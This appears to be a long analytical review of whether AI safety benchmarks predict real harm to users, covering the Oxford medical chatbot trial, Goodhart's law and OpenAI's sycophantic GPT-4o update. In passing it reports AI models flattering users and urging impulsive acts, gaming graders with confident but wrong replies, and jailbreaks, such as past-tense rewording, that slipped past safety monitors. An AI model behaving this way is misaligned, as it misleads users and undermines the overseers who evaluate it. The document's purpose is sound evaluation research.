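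The closest agreement in the study was between AgentHarm and a test that uses three known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. After adjustment for the models' general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72 across 19 models. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence that they measure the same behaviour, but not that this behaviour predicts harm to users.

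Other comparisons also find little agreement. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites an analysis by Gringras in which a model's result on one safety benchmark gave almost no information about its result on another. HELM Safety averages scores from five benchmarks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports mean pass rates between 92% and 94% on two of them and on the harmful requests in a third. Because these pass rates are so high, those parts do little to separate models in the average.

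When safety tests do agree, they may all be measuring general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score that explained around 70% of the differences in models' performance. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with this score, so developers could raise their safety scores just by building more capable models. Users would see fewer accidental mistakes, but a more capable model can also be more dangerous, as the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-2 showed.

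### Comparing scores with results outside the test

In March 2026, METR made such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that uses hidden tests to check fixes for software bugs. It measured usefulness instead of harm, but the method is the same. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project's code. They reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

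The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose fixes they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the share of tasks that ended in an acceptable fix was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke different parts of the code or failed to solve the problem.

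METR warns that the models, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after feedback, and it does not conclude that they are incapable of acceptable fixes. The newest model was from autumn 2025, and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. METR also counted every fix that failed the tests as unacceptable. In a small check, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of 27 bugs, but OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests among the hardest tasks. The study shows that the score overstated how much of the models' work was ready to use, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the benchmark ranked the models correctly.

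A medical trial measured something closer to harm. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants chose a level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

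The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%.

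The people without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. The table shows where the models' advantage disappeared. Its last row gives 95% confidence intervals for the average number of relevant conditions in a participant's answer.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | No chatbot |
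|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in the participant's answer | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

The first loss came from the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants had left out necessary information in their first message. Only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

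The second loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. Command R+ performed worst on its own and had the highest rate of relevant suggestions in conversation, but its users included the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. The differences between models are too small to support a firm ranking, but they show why a single score for a model's knowledge is not enough to evaluate the whole exchange.

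Bean and colleagues then checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

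The second test replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their accuracy in choosing care was only weakly related to that of real people; a 10-point rise among simulated patients went with a rise of only 2 to 3.3 points among real people. Their accuracy in naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people. Developers who use simulated users to make their tests more realistic therefore need to check these simulations against real users too.

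The trial's participants were not ill, so it measured their decisions rather than their health. Because it included only three models, it can test whether a benchmark predicts which medical problems users will struggle with, but it can hardly test whether the benchmark ranks models correctly. The models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with members of the public and 2026 models.

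*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers newer models. It partly repeats a different study of chatbots that recommended less urgent care than patients needed. The paper's first experiment gave the scenarios directly to models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, either as exam-style questions or as messages that a patient might write. The measured failure rate depended partly on the format, which is a reason to distrust any single failure rate. But the experiment had no human users, so it cannot show whether the communication problems in the Oxford-led trial have gone away.

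### The evidence for an evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues conclude that benchmark results do not reliably predict behaviour in the world, citing two studies in particular. In the first, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly. They used 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, with the model's replies reworded to sound warmer without changing their content. Then they asked the original and the warm models questions about general facts, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

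The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. Bengio and colleagues cite the higher range of 10 to 30 points from the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users sounded sad, and it also grew when they stated a false belief. The researchers also trained two models on the same conversations to write coldly. These did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth was probably responsible, not the extra training.

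The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench, a safety benchmark. A developer who looked only at those three tests would have missed the problem. The errors surfaced in a laboratory, partly on questions from other well-known benchmarks, and no users took part, so the experiment does not show that some harms surface only during deployment, as Bengio and colleagues infer. Ibrahim and colleagues do show that a model can score well on one test despite a serious decline on another, especially when the first test leaves out the emotional remarks that real people make.

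The second study is much larger. Bengio and colleagues report that models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers in a study of more than 300,000 real interactions. The study comes from Hippocratic AI, a company that sells healthcare AI. In *A New Realm of AI Safety & Validation*, its chief medical officer, Bhimani (2025), describes how 6,234 US nurses and doctors evaluated 307,038 calls with the company's system to test its output across many clinical situations. Such a test can find errors that exam questions miss, but it does not track whether those errors harm patients.

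The International AI Safety Report also points out that small changes in wording can defeat a model's safety training. Researchers have obtained forbidden answers by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. This weakens any prediction based on a fixed list of prompts, because users will phrase requests in ways the list does not contain.

Together, these studies give good reason to doubt that a high score guarantees good results with users. None of them measured harm across enough models to show whether safety scores are useful for comparing models.

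### Safety scores and incident data

The most direct check is to compare many models' safety scores with the rate at which each model harms its users. No published study appears to have done this.

The comparison would be difficult even for a well-funded team. Public incident reports give the number of cases but not the number of conversations in which they could have occurred, so a popular chatbot may have more reports than a small competitor even if the popular one is safer. Journalists and lawyers also look more closely at famous products. People who choose a companionship app may be lonelier than those who use a programming assistant, and a reply that is safe for one person can be dangerous for another. Developers know how many conversations their models have, but they rarely know what happens to users afterwards.

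Medical researchers have already used incident reports in another way, to write test questions. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* describes a test of a symptom checker, a program that advises patients how urgently they need care. The questions were based on real patients whose cases had reached regulators because someone had misjudged the urgency. The checker scored 91% for accuracy and 94% for safety. This shows that it can handle many situations that people had previously misjudged, but not that services using it have fewer incidents. To test that, researchers would have to score several checkers on the same cases, use the scores to predict which services will have the fewest incidents per patient, and then count the incidents.

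## What happens when the score becomes the goal

A score that predicts harm when a test is new may stop doing so once developers work to raise it. Some critics also argue that pursuing near-perfect scores takes effort away from fixing the failures that users encounter. The first claim has good support, but the second is harder to test because companies rarely disclose how they divide their time and money.

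### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI. A benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it is meant to detect, and optimising for the score weakens that correlation.

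Suppose models that mention a helpline when a user talks about suicide also tend to handle the rest of the conversation well. A grader could then treat the mention of a helpline as a quick sign of a good reply. But if a developer trains a model to add a helpline number to every reply, the score will reach 100%, though the conversations may be no better.

Pursuing an imperfect measure can backfire, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on when it does. A model's score can be written as M = G + ξ, where G is its real quality and ξ is the error in the score. The outcome depends on how often G and ξ take extreme values. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, choosing the model with the higher score remains beneficial. As extreme errors become more common, choosing by score becomes useless and eventually harmful.

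Suppose the real quality of 1,000 candidate models follows a bell curve, and ten of them, of average quality as a group, exploit a grading flaw that lifts their scores above all the others. A developer who picks at random from the top-scoring half will, on average, get a model about 0.8 standard deviations better than the mean, but one who picks from the top ten will get an exploiter, with no expected gain in quality. Something similar can happen near a benchmark's ceiling, where faulty questions may cause many of the remaining failures, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. A model then gains the last few points by fitting those faults.

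### Training towards the test and choosing what to publish

The crudest way to raise a score is to train on the test questions, which can happen by accident when they are on the internet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an early example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 correctly guessed it 57% of the time, which suggested it might have seen the questions in training.

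A model can also overfit a test that never leaked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. Developers run the same benchmark repeatedly and keep whichever settings score best, so their choices become tailored to that test. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing any item. On a test of 1,000 items, the best version will score about 96.3% on average, even though all 20 are equally good. On a new set of items, that version would score about 95%.

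Training can fit a model to its graders as well as to the test questions. The guide describes models that learn to write long, confident replies because the model scoring them gives that style higher scores, even when the facts are wrong.

Selective publication distorts comparisons much as adaptive overfitting does. If the team in the example publishes only its best result, outsiders will see an improvement that does not exist. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) points to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study led by Cohere Labs of how companies may have boosted their scores on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The study criticised the site's lack of transparency, and LMArena has published several responses. A developer could also publish safety results selectively by leaving an embarrassing benchmark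 out of a system card, and readers would have no way of knowing.

Even when nobody has gamed a score, managers can cause harm by trusting it over conflicting evidence. The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had released five major updates to the model in under a year, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful.

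OpenAI explained the training in its longer account of the episode. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals rate them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

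Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI tested the update. The *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the investigation. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the replies from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it.

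The model also generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and staff opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style.

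No release test measured the problem. OpenAI was researching related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

Managers therefore had to weigh good test results and happy users against the testers' impressions. They chose to launch, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

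Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI rolled back to was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. At the time, OpenAI was monitoring conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of distress. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases span a much longer period than the few days of the April update, and the count does not measure how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

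OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even when A/B tests look good, and it later built sycophancy tests for GPT-5.

### Which target caused the trouble

The episode supports two arguments against chasing scores. First, OpenAI trained the model to score well on a measure of users' approval, and the model became worse in a way that the measure could not detect. Lambert thinks the new reward was probably too easy to over-optimise. Second, OpenAI then gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and he argues that researchers with so many measurements easily come to believe they have measured everything important.

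But the relevant test was missing, and neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe the company trying to gain the last few points on a saturated benchmark. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests". Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI might have stopped the launch if it had used such an evaluation and taken a bad score seriously, so the episode also supports having more benchmarks. Adler is less sure and asks what such tests would have shown.

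It is also unclear how far OpenAI was pursuing engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. That October, a memo to staff set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Lambert, who had spoken to leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies, wrote that they were not thinking about user retention. He blames errors in training and evaluation. Both accounts could be right, since product managers may track a number that researchers do not use in training.

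In both cases, the misleading signals came from real people using the product. Ratings and return visits can be as bad a target as an artificial test, so a developer cannot avoid Goodhart's law just by replacing benchmarks with data from users.

### What benchmark builders and users report

The pursuit of benchmark scores does not seem to be consuming safety work inside companies, judging by the few people who have described that work to researchers. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in a university. None used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, and one described an internal system of tests that "constantly adapts".

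Two of the five doubted that published safety benchmarks were meaningful. One thought that companies often developed and publicised them as part of a public relations campaign, and the other feared that the scores could give model developers a false sense of safety. Leaked questions, saturation and Goodhart's law also came up as concerns, but only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark, and the others had no plans to. One of them had intended to maintain his, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it.

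Li and colleagues interviewed only five people, too few to represent an industry, and recruited them mainly through professional contacts and social media. The interviewees may also have described their work as more careful than it is. Even if the five had been chosen at random, finding that none used published benchmarks would be compatible with up to 45% of all such developers using them. The interviews do show that some companies have safety evaluations that outsiders cannot see, so a published score may be a poor guide to where those companies put their effort.

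For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) spoke to a broader group of 19 people in the United States: eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to clear it. One participant called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. Another had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch, and a third got nervous when colleagues proposed doing so.

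The pressure to raise scores was strongest in research. One participant said that a paper would not get published if its method failed to beat the benchmark, and another said the academic goal was to "just push the number higher". In product work, a participant who built safety tests avoided giving a single total score because one measure often improved while another got worse. This frustrated colleagues who wanted one number to optimise.

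This sample is also small, and the interviews date from September 2024. Hardy and colleagues recruited through their networks, public posts and participants' recommendations, and almost all participants were men. The two studies are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does. They suggest that pursuing benchmark scores is a larger problem in academic research than in companies' internal safety work, though the GPT-4o launch shows that a company can still let favourable numbers settle an internal disagreement.

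### Safetywashing

Effort can also be misdirected if a safety score rises with general ability, because a developer may take credit for safety work that made no difference. *Safetywashing* (2024) defined its title term as presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. It compared safety benchmarks with general ability in three steps to find out which ones allow this.

1. Put the scores of each model on a set of capability benchmarks into a table, B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because of its units.
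2. Find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This is the first principal component, PC₁. A model's capability score is its row of B multiplied by these weights.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two orders.

The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks. The table gives some of the results. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

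| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people have used on chatbots | −0.31 |
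| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench tracked general ability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. The paper concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. It also showed, nine months before the GPT-4o update, that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so a high capability score was no evidence of low sycophancy.

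When the correlation is high, a rising score on a safety benchmark is poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement, though the benchmark still has some value. The figures also come from 2024 models that ranged from very small to large. Today's leading models are closer in ability, so the correlations among them could be quite different.

The paper recommends that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. The 2026 comparison of agent benchmarks described earlier took a similar step by adjusting for the models' general knowledge. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission review of about 110 studies, cites the safetywashing results as a further reason to doubt current tests. It also concludes that record scores often take priority over wider social concerns because of commercial and competitive pressures.

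Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. This shows that a high score can be worth a lot of money to a company, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to safety. Their review deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks, so it can't show how common the problems are or weigh them against the benefits.

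### What shared targets achieve

Benchmarks became popular in AI because they helped researchers make progress. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a standard test for speech-to-text systems. Hardy and colleagues cite a history of the field that credits the test with letting researchers measure small advances quickly and build on them. DARPA and IBM also set clear goals, which made it easier for newcomers to join the field.

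Speech recognition suited this approach because its usual measure, the share of words the system gets wrong, is close to what users care about. One of the people Hardy and colleagues interviewed still found such benchmarks the only way to know whether a new training technique worked. Another said that a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem. A good sycophancy benchmark might have attracted them to the problem of flattery, although developers could then have started training models to score well on it.

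Benchmarks also catch regressions, in which a new version of a model does worse than the last. The participant who built safety tests told Hardy and colleagues that falling scores had led his coworkers to find mistakes and undo changes that were too aggressive. Some had worked late to replace a model shortly before its release. A saturated test can still catch regressions, and using it this way takes little effort compared with trying to raise its score from 99% to 100%. But it only catches problems it covers. OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update because none of them tested for it.

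### How developers divide their effort

No published study appears to have measured how much staff time, computing or money developers put into raising benchmark scores and how much they put into fixing failures seen in use. The closest substitutes are counts of research papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five large companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and factual errors. Just six company papers covered behaviour such as sycophancy or persuasion,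 and none covered addiction.

These figures fit the diversion claim but do not establish it. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they could have missed relevant work, and companies may fix failures without publishing anything. The universities had no chatbots to launch, yet only 6% of their papers dealt with the same high-risk subjects. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and do not blame the pursuit of benchmark scores.

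A later count found even less attention to users' mental health. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only ten were about threats to people's thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none was about people losing skills by relying on AI.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons: regulation, commercial incentives, the industry's influence over universities, and researchers' preference for harms that are easy to identify and for problems where they expect quick progress. The last two could involve benchmarks. Researchers have built many datasets and benchmarks for toxic language, which is visible in a single reply, whereas growing dependence on a chatbot may show only across many conversations. A benchmark may draw researchers towards the harms that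 are easiest to score, by the same process that helped speech recognition. But Chalkidis and Søgaard say their list relies heavily on their own perception, and they did not test any of the explanations.

The evidence that chasing near-perfect scores diverts effort from fixing failures that users encounter is indirect. Testing the claim would require developers' internal records of how many hours and how much computing they devote to each evaluation, and how long they take to fix a failure after users report it. If the claim is right, teams should fix failures faster once they stop trying to improve a saturated score.

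## Collecting observed failures and turning them into tests

Developers can find the failures that users encounter through their own monitoring, users' complaints, public collections of chats, news stories, lawsuits and clinics. Each source over-represents some kinds of failure. Several also don't record the number of conversations in which a failure could have occurred, so they can't be used to calculate how often it occurs.

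### Where observed failures come from

| Source | What it tends to miss | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored traffic | Failures that the monitoring software does not recognise | Yes, but usually only the developer knows it |
| User feedback | Failures that users like or do not notice | Partial, because the people who give ratings may be unusual |
| Public chat datasets | Private conversations and recent models | Yes, but only for the dataset |
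| Incident databases | Failures that nobody reported publicly | No |
| Court cases | Harm that nobody sues over | No |
| Clinicians | People who never seek care | Only the clinic's own patients |

A developer that monitors its own traffic has the fullest record, but it needs software to pick out the few conversations worth reading. To test its safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled conversations about finding software vulnerabilities from those its monitoring probes had flagged, so the sample couldn't include any the probes missed. False alarms are also a problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the search for unsafe conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The record can also be incomplete. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the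 company screens the model's replies to certain business customers but does not retain them.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic has used in several published studies of real conversations so that its staff don't have to read them. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. This can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to search for, though a summary may omit the one sentence that made a reply unsafe. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) used Clio and reports that 2.9% of conversations were about emotional or personal needs. Claude resisted what users wanted in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, which may mean that most people asked for reasonable things or that Claude was too agreeable,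 and someone has to judge the replies to find out which.

Users' ratings often identify the exact reply that went wrong, but people can also approve of bad replies, as they did with the GPT-4o update. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm. A developer who read only the conversations with a thumbs-down would miss many of the potentially harmful ones.

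Researchers outside the companies can use public datasets. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Anyone can calculate how often failures occur in these conversations. But the team warns that the users probably included many software developers, because the service ran on a website popular with them, and that anonymity may have encouraged toxic conversations. The models are also several generations old.

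Incident databases collect mainly press reports, which tend to describe an outcome and quote a few lines of the chat, rarely enough to build a test from. Court filings can contain far more. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and their complaint quoted from months of his conversations with ChatGPT. Such excerpts can show how a conversation changes over weeks, although lawyers choose them to support a claim. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death.

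Clinicians see what happened to a person but often don't see what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI has used clinicians mostly to judge replies rather than to find failures. In 2025, more than 170 clinicians helped with its work on sensitive conversations by writing ideal responses, analysing the model's replies and rating how safe those replies were.

### From a conversation to a test item

In the next stage, often called error analysis, people read conversations, record what went wrong and sort their notes into types. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a suitable case, in which someone who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognize the danger or might respond as if the person were playing, and that it could reinforce the belief by exploring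 it with curiosity.

Suppose that in a real conversation, a man mentions in his first message that he has been awake for two nights. In his ninth, he says he is invincible and plans to drive from Chicago to Los Angeles without stopping, and he asks for the fastest route. The model praises his energy and gives him directions. A team could turn this conversation into a test item in seven steps.

1. Read a sample of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a failure, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any. The team therefore reads a random sample to find common failures, and a second sample chosen by software or from complaints to find rare ones. Only the random sample can supply a rate.
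2. Note what went wrong. A useful note is specific: "Ignored two nights without sleep and helped plan a dangerous drive." A note such as "poor judgement" would be hard to sort later. Readers usually record the first mistake in a conversation, because later ones often follow from it.
3. Group the notes into failure types. This one might join others under "misses signs of mania when the user is cheerful". The number of notes in each group shows which failures are common in the sample, but a rare type may come first if it could kill someone.
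4. Write down the desired response. OpenAI wanted the model to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. A grader needs more detail, so the team specifies that the reply must warn against driving now, recommend sleep, avoid endorsing the claim of invincibility, and withhold the route. Clinicians check these requirements.
5. Select and prepare the cases. The team cuts the conversation just before the bad reply, so that a new model has to write its own. It changes identifying details but keeps the first message, because the request for directions is harmless without it. It also adds similar conversations, so that a model cannot pass by learning one story, and contrast cases, such as a rested driver planning the same trip, to catch a model that lectures every driver.
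6. Build the grader and check it against experts. Suppose experts fail 20 of 100 replies. The grader catches 15 of those and wrongly fails four good replies. It agrees with the experts on 91 of the 100 replies but misses a quarter of the failures, so the team should report both kinds of error as well as the overall agreement.
7. Hold some cases back. Before anyone works on a fix, the team divides the conversations at random. Developers can study and train on one part, and they use the other only to test the finished model. Near-copies have to stay together, or the model could pass the held-back cases by memorising their twins.

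The finished item might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | Nine messages from the user and eight replies from the old model |
| Failure type | Misses signs of mania when the user is cheerful |
| Requirements | Warns against driving now, recommends sleep, does not endorse invincibility, withholds the route |
| Severity | Potentially fatal |
| Origin | Flagged by monitoring software, with the date and the model that failed |
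| Contrast case | A rested driver wants the same route and should get it |
| Use | Held back for the final test |

OpenAI has also tested its safeguards on past failures. A monitor for GPT-5 checks whether conversations about biology contain dangerous help. Its test set included jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, as well as borderline cases. The monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in this set, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous content.

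### How graders' standards shift

People often discover what they want only by reading replies, so writing down the desired response first may not settle the standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built a tool that helps developers create automated graders and studied nine practitioners using it. The practitioners added criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria as they graded more examples. The researchers concluded that some criteria depend on the outputs people see, so nobody can fix them all in advance.

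In the case of the sleepless driver, a grader might start by passing every reply that recommends rest. The thirteenth reply recommends rest but also gives the full route "for when you're ready". The grader decides this is unacceptable and adds a requirement that replies withhold the route. The grader now needs to recheck the first twelve replies, since some of them may also have given the route.

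A grader's standards can also drift lower over time. If every reply includes a needless paragraph of praise, a tired grader may start to see it as normal. To guard against this, a team can keep a few early examples with agreed grades and mix them into later batches.

A better model can also expose faults in a rubric. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and carries out tasks, scored 91.4% on a test of factual questions, while the older o3 scored 95.4%. Staff examined the answers and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had revealed possible flaws in the rubric, such as relying on Wikipedia where it may have been wrong, and OpenAI considered changing the test. For GPT-5, OpenAI compared a grading model with people who checked the same factual claims, and the two agreed 75% of the time. Staff inspected the disagreements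 and found that the grading model tended to spot more real errors than the people did, so human grades are a useful check but can also be wrong.

Each change to a rubric breaks the comparison with earlier scores unless the team regrades the old replies. OpenAI warns that its measurements of sensitive conversations may not be comparable over time because its definitions and methods keep changing. A team can reduce this problem by numbering each version of the rubric, running the old model again under the new version, and making all its changes before it looks at the held-back cases.

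### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

In July 2025, OpenAI wrote in the ChatGPT agent system card that its Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation had become "relatively saturated". The evaluation tests whether a model complies with requests that OpenAI's policies forbid. ChatGPT agent scored 100% in six of its eight categories and at least 98.8% in the other two. OpenAI again described the evaluation as relatively saturated when it released GPT-5 in August.

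OpenAI introduced a replacement called Production Benchmarks, with longer conversations and deliberately harder cases. OpenAI judged ChatGPT agent level with o3 on the Standard set, but ChatGPT agent beat o3 in all 11 categories of the new set. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the clearest comparison, with scores for four models on both sets. The table shows how often each model avoided unsafe output.

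| Subject and test set | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, Standard | 99.5% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm intent, Production | 95.0% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Self-harm instructions, Production | 91.0% | 89.9% | 90.1% | 73.5% |
| Violent wrongdoing, Standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Violent wrongdoing, Production | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% | 63.3% |

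GPT-4o tied for first place on self-harm in the Standard set but came last in both of the new set's self-harm categories. On violent wrongdoing, four models with identical scores in the Standard set were spread over 21 points in the new one. The new set can distinguish models that the Standard set could not. However, its conversations differ in both length and difficulty, so the scores cannot show which difference exposed the weaknesses.

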